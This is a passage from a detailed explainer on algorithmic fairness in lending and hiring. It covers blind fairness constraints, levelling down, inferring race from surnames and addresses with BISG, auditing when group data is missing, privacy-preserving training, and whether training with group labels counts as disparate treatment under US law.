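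| Customers leaving | Marital status | 49% | 84% | 80% → 79% | 100% |

The constraint worked well on two data sets, did little on a third and had a small opposite effect on the other two. Lipton and colleagues attributed the credit result to the constraint only approximating the p% rule. Zafar and colleagues had come much closer to parity on the same census income data, so the census result may also depend on how the method was run. The table is therefore better evidence of the reliability of group thresholds than of the most a blind constraint can achieve.

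Constrained training also makes it unclear what a model's score estimates, which is a problem for anyone who needs more than a yes or no. A score of 0.6 from an ordinary model estimates a 60% chance that the applicant will repay, and a lender can use it to set an interest rate. After constrained training, the score also reflects the applicant's probable group.

### Reading the group from a network's last layer

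A linear model's weights show how much it relies on hair length, but a neural network's weights are much harder to interpret. Lohaus, Kleindessner and colleagues therefore tested whether a person's group could be predicted from a network's last layer, which turns each input into a list of numbers. The network's final score is a weighted sum of these numbers, so if a linear model can predict the group from them, the score can depend on the group too.

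They used the CelebA photographs and nine of the annotated attributes, such as smiling, glasses, sex and youth. Each experiment took one attribute as the label and another as the protected attribute, which gave 72 combinations. For each combination, they trained networks with a penalty on the gap between the groups' average scores, set at twelve strengths.

In 71 of the 72 combinations, the protected attribute became easier to predict from the last layer as the penalty grew, and the trend was statistically significant in 62 of them. When the task was to predict whether annotators had called someone attractive, the person's sex could be predicted with 98% accuracy, an increase of more than 8 points. Only 16 combinations treated sex or youth as the protected attribute. The others used traits such as black hair, so they are evidence of a general mechanism more than of discrimination.

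A penalty for unequal treatment can make a network better at telling groups apart. A network trained only to recognise smiles needs little information about a person's sex. If it must also give men and women equal average scores, it has to distinguish between them to raise one group's scores and lower the other's. Lohaus and colleagues saw this in plots of the last layer, where men and women were mixed together without the penalty and formed largely separate clusters with it. They found similar patterns with a smaller network, with massaged training labels and with a second set of photographs labelled by race and gender, though not equally strongly in every case.

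A network may contain information that it doesn't use. In the attractiveness task, sex was already about 90% predictable from the network without any fairness penalty. To test whether this information affected decisions, Lohaus and colleagues needed a model in which they could control its use.

### The two-headed network

They built a network with two outputs, or heads, that share the same last layer $z(x)$. One head, $f$, predicts the label. The other, $g$, predicts the group, and its training pushes it towards 0 for one group and 1 for the other. After training, they combined the two into a single score,

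$$F(x) = f(x) + a_1 g(x) + a_2,$$

and chose $a_1$ and $a_2$ to give the highest accuracy within a chosen limit on the parity gap.

Suppose that $a_1 = 2$ and $a_2 = -1$. Someone with $g(x) = 0$ gets a positive decision if $f(x)$ is above 1, while someone with $g(x) = 1$ needs only a score above −1, so the decision depends on $g$ when $f(x)$ is between −1 and 1. In practice, 94% of the group head's outputs were within 0.1 of 0 or 1, so the model behaved almost exactly like one with a separate threshold for each predicted group.

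Nobody could tell this from the finished network's design. Both heads are weighted sums of the same numbers, so their sum is one too:

$$F(x) = (w_f + a_1 w_g)\cdot z(x) + (b_f + a_1 b_g + a_2).$$

Here $w_f$ and $w_g$ are the heads' weights and $b_f$ and $b_g$ their constants. The merged network has a single head and the same architecture as a network trained with a fairness penalty.

With sex as the protected attribute, the two-headed method could cut the parity gap by at least 80% for all eight labels. Massaging could do this for four labels, and the penalty for one. For the attractiveness label, the two-headed method was 77.0% accurate at that level of reduction, compared with 77.2% for thresholds based on each person's recorded sex.

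Lohaus and colleagues then looked for values of $a_1$ and $a_2$ that would make the two-headed model imitate a network trained with the penalty. In the attractiveness task, the imitation agreed with the penalised network about as often as did a second network trained the same way from a different random start. Conversely, subtracting a multiple of the group head's output from the penalised network's score largely recovered the decisions of an unconstrained network, so the penalty had in effect added a term for sex to the original score.

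Finally, Lohaus and colleagues left each person's $f(x)$ unchanged and replaced $g(x)$ with the median value for the other group. This counterfactual swap changed up to 30% of decisions in the imitation of the fairest network, whereas retraining a network from a different random start changed only about 7%. With massaging, the swap changed up to 35%. Some people in one group would have gained a positive decision, and some in the other would have lost one.

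### How far the findings reach

The swap changes the imitation, not the penalised network itself, so the conclusion is only as reliable as the match between them. Retraining changes the decisions for some people anyway, so the test can't prove that any particular person got a different decision because of their sex. It can only show that more decisions depend on sex than chance variation would explain, and it can't show even that when the correction is small. In the smiling task, the penalty reduced the gap only from 15 points to 10, and the swap changed too few decisions to distinguish its effect from retraining noise.

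Lohaus and colleagues did not test methods such as adversarial training, which are meant to remove group information from the representation. They expect these methods to behave differently, at least in the last layer, although earlier layers might still distinguish the groups.

Photographs are also an easy case, because a network can recognise sex in them almost perfectly. Tables often contain much less information about group membership, as with the Taiwanese credit records. A constrained model trained on such a table can't reproduce group thresholds closely. It is more likely to behave like the admissions model, which moved some people in the wrong direction because it misclassified their group.

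*Debiasing Without Protected Attributes* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence that text contains usable clues. The researchers removed information about traits such as gender and nationality from language models' representations, using people's descriptions of themselves instead of recorded labels. On data from the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange, this often worked at least as well as using the labels, so the self-descriptions evidently contained much of the same information. But the researchers aimed to erase that information and did not test whether a model trained for parity would exploit it.

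### Whether the reordering is worth it

Blind constrained training can be useful even if group thresholds are more accurate, because group thresholds may be illegal, as they are for employment tests in the US. Where they are illegal, the alternative to blind constrained training is to leave the gap between groups as it is.

On that comparison, blind training can look reasonable. In the lending example, far more people in group B gain loans than lose them under the best blind rule that equalizes approval rates. Someone who cares mainly about the group's overall access to credit may accept the unfairness to those who lose out.

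This calculation treats people's features as fixed. Fazelpour and Lipton (2020), in *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective*, consider what happens when applicants respond to the rule. A blind constraint in computer science admissions would favour applicants in subfields that more women have chosen, such as human-computer interaction, and count against those in male-dominated ones such as machine learning. A woman who wanted to work in machine learning would be at a disadvantage because few women had done so. Over time, the rule could reinforce the segregation that helped cause the original gap. Fazelpour and Lipton describe this risk but don't measure it, and its size would depend on how much applicants know about the rule.

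### Levelling down

A constraint can also close a gap by making some people worse off and nobody better off, which philosophers call levelling down. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, explain why this happens. Parity requires two rates to be equal but doesn't set their level, so approving everyone satisfies it, as does approving no one. Developers usually choose the most accurate option that satisfies parity. Accuracy tends to fall least when the least certain decisions are changed, whether that means more approvals in one group or fewer in the other.

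Suppose the lender may use group membership and can make any number of loans. It could approve 300 more people with weak records in group B, which would bring both groups' approval rates to 80%. Or it could refuse all 300 people with middling records in group A, which would bring both rates to 50%. Each rule is 67.5% accurate, since approving a weak applicant loses as much accuracy as refusing a middling one. The first rule results in 600 more loans, but a reader given only the accuracy and the parity gap could not tell the two rules apart.

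Levelling down is worse when the lender can't see group membership, because its refusals then fall on both groups. To close the gap by refusals alone, it would have to reject all the middling northerners and a third of the strong ones. Both groups would then have an approval rate of about 43%, so even group B, which started at 50%, would get fewer loans. A lender that cared only about accuracy would not choose this rule, because it is 61.6% accurate and the blind rule that adds loans instead is 66.8% accurate. But when few people qualify, refusing people can reduce accuracy less than adding loans. On the Bank data, the constraint of Zafar and colleagues narrowed the gap only by removing clients from the positive class.

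Mittelstadt and colleagues ran example code from two popular fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and AI Fairness 360. In both, parity came from raising one group's rate and lowering the other's. They could not tell whether the losses were necessary for the gains, so they could not tell whether this was levelling down in the strict sense. For Fairlearn, they had also allowed deeper decision trees so that the model could distinguish the groups. They warn that a model that can't distinguish them may raise or lower every group's rate, with no guarantee of which.

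The clearest evidence of harm to every group comes from image recognition. In *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022) tested a range of methods for equalising error rates between men and women on CelebA. Averaged over 13 labels, all the existing methods lowered accuracy for both sexes, and they narrowed the gap only because the group with the higher accuracy lost more. All but one of the methods they compared also lowered true positive rates, the measure that equal opportunity compares between groups.

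Zietlow and colleagues blame the networks' capacity. Because large networks make almost no errors on their training data, the easiest way to narrow the gap on new photographs is to do worse on all of them. Their remedy was to add varied synthetic photographs to the training data. With 10,000 real training images, this raised accuracy in the worse-off group from 85.7% to 85.9%, while the gap in true positive rates widened from 23 points to 25. Anyone judging by the gap alone would have considered this small improvement a failure. The argument does not apply directly to demographic parity, which even a perfect classifier can violate.

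*Fair Without Leveling Down* (Maheshwari, Bellet and colleagues, 2023) found a similar pattern for groups defined by several attributes at once. Popular training methods improved the usual fairness measures by harming the best-off group, without helping the worst-off.

On tabular data, by contrast, positive decisions shift from one group to the other rather than levelling down. *Software Fairness Dilemma* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) applied eight methods to 32 tasks with a single protected attribute, using data such as Adult, Compas and Bank. Across the 256 combinations of method and task, the disadvantaged group's rate of positive decisions rose significantly in 64% and fell in 3%, while the advantaged group's rate fell in 52% and rose in 7%. These results don't isolate the effect of blindness, because some of the methods are group-aware and one of them, FairMask, explicitly predicts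 each person's protected attribute from their other features.

The researchers disagree partly because they measure different things. Zietlow and colleagues mainly compare accuracy, while Chen and colleagues compare rates of positive decisions and of correct and mistaken approvals. With group thresholds and 1,300 loans, the lender's accuracy falls from 75% to 72% in group A and from 66% to 63% in group B. Both groups are worse off by that measure, but 150 more people in group B have a loan. Lowering accuracy for everyone is hard to defend in a cancer test, where it matters to every patient, but most applicants for loans or jobs care more about whether they get one.

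Levelling down also occurs in group-aware methods. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) found that threshold optimisation, which uses group-specific thresholds, met its constraint by lowering performance by a similar amount in every group. Across all methods, an apparent gain in fairness hid a loss of performance 70% of the time. Noise can easily look like harm on this measure, since retraining an ordinary model from a different random start gave a rate of 55%. Almost all of the excess over 55% came from threshold optimisation.

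In simulations in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), an advertising platform that had to show high-stakes ads equally to men and women sometimes did so by showing fewer to men, without any benefit to women. Requiring the platform to keep the total number of ads constant prevented this. Under a legal settlement, Meta adopted a system to even out who sees such ads, but it has no such requirement. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) found that the system reduced disparities but raised advertisers' costs, so fewer people saw the ads.

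Developers can directly forbid levelling down. Mittelstadt and colleagues propose setting a minimum acceptable rate for every group instead of requiring equal rates, and the toolkit *OxonFair* (2024) has an option that stops approval rates from falling during its search. This suits a medical test that can flag more patients for a second look, but it doesn't help a lender with a fixed number of loans.

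## Training when group membership is unknown

The training methods described so far require data on which group each past applicant belonged to. Many companies don't have this data, often because the law restricts collecting it. They can guess people's groups, let a third party hold the group data, or use a method that works without group labels.

### Limits on collecting the data

In the United States, Regulation B generally bars lenders from asking applicants about their race, colour, religion, national origin or sex. The main exception is home mortgages, where lenders must ask for some of this information so that regulators can look for discrimination. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) notes that credit card and car loan companies must show that they don't discriminate by race but can't require applicants to state theirs. They may invite people to volunteer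 the information for compliance checks only, but the people who answer may differ from those who don't. Health insurers similarly can ask new members about race but can't get the same information about existing ones.

Unless an exception applies, EU data protection law prohibits companies from processing "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation. Sex and age are not on the list, so a European lender can often train with them. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice held that the prohibition also covers data that reveal a listed trait indirectly, so it probably applies to a lender that guesses customers' ethnicity from their surnames.

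The EU's AI Act of 2024 made an exception for detecting and correcting bias. At first the exception covered only providers of high-risk AI systems, which include most systems for credit scoring and recruitment. An amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, extended the exception to companies that use high-risk systems and to providers and users of other AI systems. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

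Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a*, a company may process the data only if doing so is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would be inadequate for the purpose. The company must restrict access and reuse, keep the data away from other parties, and record why it needed them. It must also delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.

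The exception covers correcting bias as well as detecting it, so it probably allows a lender to train with a fairness constraint. But a lender that deletes the data afterwards may have to collect them again when it next retrains. The exception also takes effect before most of the duties it supports, because the same amendment delayed the obligations for many high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). In late 2026, a European bank may use ethnicity data to test its credit model under these conditions, but the AI Act does not yet require it to do so.

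### Guessing race from surname and address

The best-known way to infer missing group membership in the United States is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). Elliott, Morrison and colleagues presented it in 2009 for health insurers that lacked data on their members' race. US regulators later used it in fair lending cases. According to Chen and colleagues, it supported a $98 million fine against a major car lender.

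BISG starts with the racial make-up of everyone in the country who has a person's surname, then updates it using the person's neighbourhood. For surname $s$, neighbourhood $g$ and race $r$, the formula is

$$P(A=r \mid s,g) = \frac{P(A=r \mid s)\,P(g \mid A=r)}{\sum_{r'} P(A=r' \mid s)\,P(g \mid A=r')}.$$

The term $P(g \mid A=r)$ is the share of the country's people of race $r$ who live in that neighbourhood. Both sets of figures come from the census.

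In the 2010 census, about 46% of people with the surname Williams were white and 48% were black. Suppose someone named Williams lives in a census tract with 4,000 residents, of whom 70% are white and 20% are black.

| | White | Black | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of people named Williams | 45.8% | 47.7% | 6.5% |
| Residents of the tract | 2,800 | 800 | 400 |
| US population in 2010 (millions) | 197 | 37.7 | 74.2 |
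| Tract residents per million in the US | 14.2 | 21.2 | 5.4 |
| First row times fourth row | 6.5 | 10.1 | 0.4 |
| Probability | 38% | 60% | 2% |

BISG assigns this person a higher probability of being black than of being white, even though most of the neighbours are white. The address raises the probability of being black because the tract's black share is well above the national 12%.

If the tract were instead 90% white and 3% black, the same calculation would give an 83% chance that a Williams is white and a 15% chance that they are black. Assigning each person their most likely race would then label every black Williams in that tract as white.

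Elliott and colleagues tested BISG on 1.9 million members of a national health plan who had reported their own race. The AUC was 0.93 overall, and the average correlation between BISG's probabilities and self-reported race was 0.76. Accuracy varies by group. Many Hispanic and Asian Americans have distinctive surnames, but black and white Americans share many surnames, so BISG relies more on addresses to tell them apart. It performs poorly for Native American and multiracial people.

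The usefulness of BISG also depends on how its probabilities are used. Baines and Courchane (2014), in a study for a car finance trade group, applied BISG to mortgage applicants whose race they knew. When they counted applicants as black only if their probability of being black was at least 80%, they identified fewer than a quarter of the black applicants.

In *Misclassification and Bias in Predictions of Individual Ethnicity from Administrative Records* (2024), Argyle and Barber found that BISG was most likely to misclassify members of minorities as white if they lived in wealthy, highly educated areas. Lenders are also most likely to approve these people.

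The formula assumes that surname and neighbourhood are independent among people of the same race. This is wrong if, for example, Chinese and Indian Americans live in different places, since the census counts both as Asian. BISG also assumes that applicants are typical of their neighbours. If most of the people in a mixed tract who can afford to apply for a mortgage are white, the census figures will overstate how many applicants are black.

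### How guesses distort a measured gap

An analyst can use the probabilities in two ways. For a thresholded estimate, the analyst assigns people to a group if their probability of belonging to it exceeds a cut-off, drops everyone else, and compares the groups' approval rates. For a weighted estimate, the analyst counts everyone in each group in proportion to their probability of belonging to it. Someone with an 80% chance of belonging to group A counts as 0.8 of a person in A and 0.2 in B.

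The original lending rule, which approves everyone with a strong or middling record, has a true gap of 30 points. The table shows the gap an auditor would measure if they didn't know each person's group but knew how common each group is among people with the same postcode, or the same postcode and record.

| Method | Probabilities from postcode | Probabilities from postcode and record |
|---|---|---|
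| Cut-off of 50% | 18 points | 18 points |
| Cut-off of 75% | 18 points | 59 points |
| Cut-off of 85% | Nobody classified | 100 points |
| Weighted | 11 points | 30 points |

With probabilities from both features, the thresholded estimate ranges from 18 to 100 points, depending on the cut-off. At 85%, only strong northerners and weak southerners are typical enough of their groups to be counted. The lender approves all of these northerners and none of these southerners, so the estimate is 100 points. A stricter cut-off makes each label more reliable but the sample less representative.

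Chen and colleagues worked out the error in both methods. As the sample grows, the weighted estimate of group A's approval rate differs from the true rate by

$$-\frac{E[\text{Cov}(\mathbf{1}\{A=a\}, \hat{Y} \mid Z)]}{P(A=a)},$$

where $Z$ is the information behind the probabilities and $\mathbf{1}\{A=a\}$ is 1 for members of group A and 0 for others. The covariance is positive if members of A are more likely to get approval than members of B with the same $Z$. This is true in both postcodes of the lending example. The covariance is 0.048 in each, so the estimate for group A is $0.048/0.5 = 9.6$ points too low. The estimate for group B is too high by the same amount, and the gap looks 19 points smaller than it is.

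The error disappears if the decision doesn't depend on group once $Z$ is known. A group-blind classifier meets this condition whenever $Z$ includes all of its inputs, which is why the weighted estimate in the last column is exact. A lender with accurate group probabilities for every combination of features could measure its classifier's parity gap without any applicant's group label. BISG doesn't provide these probabilities, because it leaves out income, credit history and everything else the classifier uses.

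The error in a thresholded estimate is more complicated because it depends on differences both within and between neighbourhoods. In an invented example from Chen and colleagues, a lender favours the disadvantaged group at every income level, but that group is poorer overall, so its approval rate is still 10 points lower. Assigning people to groups by neighbourhood gives an estimated gap of 46 points.

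Chen and colleagues then tested both methods on about 17 million US mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012, for which the applicants' true race was available. They estimated race probabilities from census tracts alone, because the public data omit surnames. Thresholded estimates exaggerated the gaps in approval rates between white applicants and black or Hispanic ones, and weighted estimates understated them. Thresholding exaggerated the gaps mainly because a high cut-off counts only the black and Hispanic applicants who live in tracts dominated by their own group, and they had lower approval rates than those living elsewhere.

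Lowering the cut-off from 90% to 50% reduced the share of people left out from 63% to 6.5% and reduced the error. Chen and colleagues warn against reading this as support for a low cut-off, because two opposite errors happened to offset each other more at 50% and might not do so in other data.

### Bounds on the true gap

An auditor who can't correct the error can still calculate how large or small the true gap could be. Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019), in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, consider an auditor with two data sets. One contains decisions and proxies but not group membership, and the other, such as a census, contains proxies and group membership but not decisions.

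Suppose that among people with proxy value $z$, a share $p$ belongs to group A and a share $q$ gets approval. The share who do both must satisfy the Fréchet-Hoeffding inequalities:

$$\max(0,\ p+q-1) \ \le\ P(A=a, \hat{Y}=1 \mid Z=z) \ \le\ \min(p, q).$$

In the lending example, 800 of the 1,000 northerners belong to group A and 740 northerners get loans, so between 540 and 740 of those loans go to group A. In the south, where 200 people belong to group A and 560 people get loans, the number is between 0 and 200. Group A's overall approval rate could therefore be anything from 54% to 94%. The rest of the 1,300 loans go to group B, whose rate would be 76% in the first case and 36% in the second. The gap could be anywhere from 22 points in favour of group B to 58 points in favour of group A, so the auditor can't tell which group has the higher approval rate.

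More data of the same kind wouldn't narrow this range, because every gap within it fits the two data sets equally well. Better proxies would narrow it, and if the auditor knew both postcode and record, the upper and lower bounds would both be 30 points.

Equal opportunity is harder to check, because it also depends on who would have repaid. Kallus and colleagues show that the possible gaps in true positive rates form an interval too. In the lending example, the true gap is 24 points, but the interval runs from 3 to 52 even when the auditor uses both postcode and record. The auditor knows, for instance, how many northerners with weak records repaid, but not how many of them were in group A. To narrow the interval, the auditor would have to add an assumption, such as that people with the same record repay equally often in each group.

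### Parity for the wrong groups

A lender could label everyone with their most likely group and train a classifier for parity between the labelled groups. Generali Lince and colleagues prove that the classifier can still be unfair to the actual groups, even if it is perfectly fair to the guessed ones. They suspect that specialists already knew this, but they found no published proof.

Their counterexample uses a single feature $x$ between 0 and 1, which is also the outcome to predict. The table restates it for 1,000 people in each group.

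| Feature $x$ | Group A | Group B | Most likely group | Fair prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.25 | 400 | 0 | A | 0.30 to 0.55 |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 400 | 0 | A | 0.55 to 0.80 |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 0 | 600 | B | 0.30 to 0.55 |
| 0.75 to 1 | 200 | 400 | B | 0.55 to 0.80 |

The most accurate prediction that is fair to the guessed groups adds 0.3 to $x$ for people labelled A and subtracts 0.2 for people labelled B. Both labelled groups then have predictions spread evenly between 0.3 and 0.8. If a lender approves everyone with a prediction above 0.55, it approves 400 of the 800 people labelled A and 600 of the 1,200 labelled B, half of each group.

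But the true approval rates are 60% for group A and 40% for group B. The group labels are right for 90% of people, but the 200 people mislabeled are the members of group A with the highest values of $x$. The lender treats them as group B and approves them all. Without any correction, the lender would have approved the 1,000 people with the highest $x$, who include 80% of group B and 20% of group A, so training on the labels reversed the gap.

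Applying a group-aware rule to guessed labels can also fail, as the lender found when it combined group thresholds with guesses from postcodes. Generali Lince and colleagues tested this approach on data about 20,649 law students and 1,994 American communities. It gave a worse trade-off between accuracy and fairness than their own method, which uses the probability of belonging to each group. On the communities data, it was also worse than an earlier group-blind method. Using probabilities avoids the problem of hard labels, but learning them still requires data on people whose group is known.

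### Correcting for errors in the labels

If the errors in the labels follow a simple pattern, a lender can adjust for them. Lamy, Zhong and colleagues (2019), in *Noise-Tolerant Fair Classification*, assume that the errors have nothing to do with a person's features once their true group is known. Let $\alpha$ be the share of people labelled A who really belong to B, and $\beta$ the share of people labelled B who really belong to A. Each labelled group is then a mixture of the true groups, and

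$$\text{gap between labels} = (1-\alpha-\beta) \times \text{true gap}.$$

With postcode as the label, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both 0.2. The original lending rule has a gap of 18 points between north and south, so the true gap is $18/0.6 = 30$ points. To keep the true gap below 5 points, the lender would train with a limit of 3 points on the labels. Any training method with a fairness constraint can use this correction, as long as the lender knows the two error rates.

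The assumption fails if the classifier uses the same information as the group labels. The best blind rule with equal approval rates uses postcode and approves 53% of northerners and 77% of southerners. The true gap between the groups is zero, but an auditor using postcode labels would measure a gap of 24 points in favour of group B, and the correction would increase it to 41. If the lender removed postcode from the classifier, the correction would work again, but the most accurate fair rule would be right only 56% of the time. A model with BISG labels has this problem if it uses addresses or anything that varies with them, such as house prices.

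A more cautious approach is to require fairness under every plausible set of group labels. *Robust Optimization for Fairness with Noisy Protected Groups* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2020) does this using only a bound on how many labels are wrong. It trains the classifier to meet the fairness limit even under the worst-case group assignments within that bound. A second version narrows the possible assignments with group probabilities from another data set, as Kallus and colleagues do. In the paper's experiments, classifiers trained in the ordinary way on the noisy labels often violated the fairness limit for the true groups. The robust methods met the limit more reliably but were less accurate, especially the version that used only the error bound.

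The accuracy loss comes from guarding against cases that may never occur. If 20% of the postcode labels could be wrong in any way, each group's approval rate could be 20 points higher or lower than the rate for its label. To guarantee a small gap, the lender would have to give everyone nearly the same chance of a loan.

Diana, Gill and colleagues (2021), in *Multiaccurate Proxies for Downstream Fairness*, change how the proxy itself is made. They assume that one organisation has data on people's groups and builds a proxy $g(x)$, which another organisation then uses to train a classifier. The proxy doesn't need to predict anyone's group well. For demographic parity, it only has to satisfy

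$$E\big[(g(X) - \mathbf{1}\{A=a\})\,h(X)\big] = 0$$

for every classifier $h$ that the second organisation might choose, including one that approves everyone. This condition means that when people count towards group A according to $g(x)$, each classifier's approval rate for the group comes out exactly right.

For example, a proxy that assigns 0.8 to every northerner and 0.2 to every southerner works for classifiers that use only postcode. It fails for the original lending rule, which uses the credit record, because it gives the weighted estimate of 11 points. The first organisation therefore has to know what kinds of classifier the second might build. Its data must also come from a population similar to the second's, because a proxy that works for members of a health plan may not work for people applying for car loans.

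Lin and Booth try to avoid using any group data. They assume that some features have a different distribution in each group and use a mixture model to find the groups. The algorithm alternates between estimating each person's chance of belonging to each cluster and updating the description of the clusters. It then removes the part of every feature that the cluster probabilities can predict and trains a model on what is left, adding a penalty if the model's predictions depend on the clusters.

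Lin and Booth report that, in tests on Adult, Compas and heart arrhythmia data, the method could substantially reduce gaps between groups with a modest loss of accuracy. It is difficult to know what the clusters represent. A division in a lender's data could reflect race, but it could also reflect age or whether applicants live in cities or the countryside. For classification, Lin and Booth choose among possible clusterings partly by preferring small differences in outcomes between clusters. That could favour a clustering unrelated to race, because a random division of applicants would also have small differences.

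### Encrypted attributes

People can also disclose their group without the company seeing it. In *Blind Justice* (2018), Kilbertus, Gascón and colleagues propose that customers split the information between the company and a regulator using secret sharing. Suppose a customer's group is coded as 1. Their device picks a random digit, such as 6, for the company and sends 5 to the regulator. The two shares add up to 11, whose last digit is 1, but either share alone is a random digit.

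The company and the regulator then train the model together using secure multiparty computation, a set of protocols for calculating with such shares without revealing them. The company gets a model trained with a fairness constraint, and the regulator can check that the model satisfies it. Because customers report their own group, the method avoids the errors of BISG, but it requires honest answers and a regulator willing to take part. In the EU, the AI Act's ban on giving other parties access to the data might also be an obstacle, even though neither the company nor the regulator could read the data alone.

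Encryption protects the data during training, but the finished model can still reveal it. In *Differentially Private Fair Learning*, Jagielski, Kearns and colleagues (2019) give the example of a support vector machine, a classifier that stores some of its training cases. If race is one of its features, anyone with the model can read the race of the people in those cases. They add that similar leaks are possible even when race is not an input.

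They instead propose differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's data can affect the result. If one person's group were recorded differently, the probability of getting any particular model would change by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$, where a smaller $\varepsilon$ means more privacy. This ensures that a company can learn little more about a person's race than if that person had refused to give it, though the company can still guess race from postcodes.

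One of their algorithms adapts the reductions approach and produces a group-blind classifier. It adds random noise to the opponent's measurements of unfairness, and the learner also chooses its classifiers partly at random. Ordinarily, more rounds of the game bring the result closer to the best fair classifier. With privacy, each extra round uses the data again and requires more noise, so longer training can make the result worse. The loss of accuracy shrinks as the number of people grows but is greater if one group is small. Jagielski and colleagues also give evidence that privacy reduces accuracy more when the classifier has to be group-blind, because changing one person's data can then have a much larger effect on the error of the best fair classifier.

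### Protecting the worst-served people

Some methods identify the people a model serves worst and train it to do better for them, without inferring which group anyone belongs to.

Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, were concerned about services that learn from their users. A speech recogniser that works badly for people with a certain accent will lose those users, and with less data from them it will get even worse. They train a model to do as well as possible for the worst-off group that makes up at least a chosen share of the population. Since they don't know the groups, they guard against every group of that size. In practice, training minimises

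$$E\big[\max(0,\ \ell(\theta; X, Y) - \eta)^2\big]^{1/2}$$

multiplied by a constant, plus $\eta$, where $\ell$ is each person's loss. People with a loss below the threshold $\eta$ have no influence, and those far above it have the most. The smaller the groups to protect, the larger the constant and the more training concentrates on the highest losses. In an experiment with a text autocomplete system, this improved satisfaction among people typing tweets in African American English.

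A high loss can also mean that a label is wrong or that someone is unusual, so Hashimoto and colleagues' method may concentrate on errors in the data. Lahoti, Beutel and colleagues try to avoid this in *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning* (2020) by training an adversary to weight the training cases so that the learner's total loss rises. The weights must depend on the features and labels, so the adversary can pick out kinds of people the model serves badly but can't easily target isolated mistakes. In their tests, this method generally ranked people in the worst-off group more accurately than Hashimoto and colleagues' method did.

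Both methods are designed to reduce errors, not to produce demographic parity, which even a perfect classifier can violate. The original lending rule already makes the most accurate decision for each of the six kinds of applicant, so no other rule could lower the error rate for any group defined by record and postcode. Protecting the worst-served of those groups would therefore not require changing the rule, and the gap in approval rates would remain.

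The people such a method protects may not belong to the legally protected group, either. The lending rule misjudges 40% of applicants with middling or weak records and only 10% of those with strong ones. A method that targets high error rates would concentrate on the middling and weak applicants, of whom 500 belong to group A and 800 to group B. *Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm*, the 2025 method that forms its own groups, likewise aims at accuracy within each group. These goals make more sense for a speech recogniser or a medical test, where everybody wants a correct result, than for a lender trying to equalise approval rates.

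## Whether training with group labels is itself disparate treatment

A lender that has group labels, or good guesses at them, still has to determine whether it may legally train with them. The finished model does not use an applicant's group as an input, but the lender used people's groups to choose that model. No US court appears to have ruled on a fairness constraint, so the arguments draw on cases about exams, school admissions and voting districts.

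A likely plaintiff in the lending example is a member of group A who lives in the north and has a middling credit record. The original rule would have approved this person, but the best blind rule with equal approval rates gives them a 29% chance of a loan. Whether group membership caused the change depends on which counterfactual one considers.

| Imagined change | Chance of a loan |
|---|---|
| None | 29% |
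| The applicant belongs to group B, with the same record and postcode | 29% |
| The rule treats living in the north as a sign of group B instead of group A | 100% |
| The lender never used group labels in training | 100% |

In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the Supreme Court explained that one finds a cause by changing one thing at a time and seeing whether the outcome changes. Changing the applicant's own group never changes a group-blind classifier's output, because group is not an input, so the classifier passes this test. Critics of the design instead change the inferred group or the lender's decision to use group labels, and the classifier fails the test.

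### The argument that the design is lawful

Defenders of training with group labels can point to a passage in *Ricci*, the case about New Haven's firefighters. Although the city lost, the majority wrote that an employer may consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that people of every race have a fair opportunity. The city erred by throwing out the results after candidates had studied for the exam and taken it. On this reading, a lender that changes its model before anyone applies is like an employer designing a test before giving it.

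*Race-Aware Algorithms* (Kim, 2022) makes a similar argument. Because most predictive models use existing records instead of a special exam, applicants have no settled expectation that a company will keep the same model, so *Ricci* matters little to changes that apply only in the future. Kim also doubts that a rejected applicant can show what would have happened otherwise. Developers choose the data, the features and the outcome to predict, and equally good models can disagree about the same person. Removing one person from the training data can change someone else's result. There is therefore no single correct model that the applicant can claim a right to.

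This reply is strong when a constraint changes a few borderline decisions, but weaker when the correction is large. In the lending example, a lender that repeatedly retrained without the constraint would approve the middling northerners nearly every time.

Kim does not defend every use of group labels in training, and calls the status of fully automated methods "quite uncertain". A model is easier to defend if its designers can give a substantive reason for each change. For example, they might drop supervisors' evaluations after discovering that supervisors marked down black employees who were as productive as their colleagues. Kim also considers it safe to change the outcome that a model predicts. One health care algorithm used medical spending to estimate how ill patients were, which understated the needs of black patients because they received less care at the same level of illness. Predicting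 chronic conditions instead substantially reduced the disparity. A model becomes harder to defend the more it seems to aim at proportional outcomes regardless of anything else, as it would under a strict demographic parity constraint.

Harned and Wallach have defended the design more confidently. According to Kim, they consider it "just right" because it uses race to remove bias but not to make predictions. Several vendors of hiring software advertise that they work this way. But Kim points out that an employer could also use race in training to find the best proxies for being black and then reject applicants who had them. That would plainly be disparate treatment even though the finished model never received anyone's race, so withholding race at prediction time cannot be enough to make a model lawful.

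### The argument that it is disparate treatment

Bent (2020), in *Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal?*, argues that a designer who deliberately puts a protected trait into a model's programming shows enough intent for disparate treatment. The law already forbids employers from weighting the parts of an exam differently by race, even if they have good evidence that the written part predicts success for white candidates and the practical part for others. To find out who was harmed, a court could compare the model's results with and without the fairness constraint.

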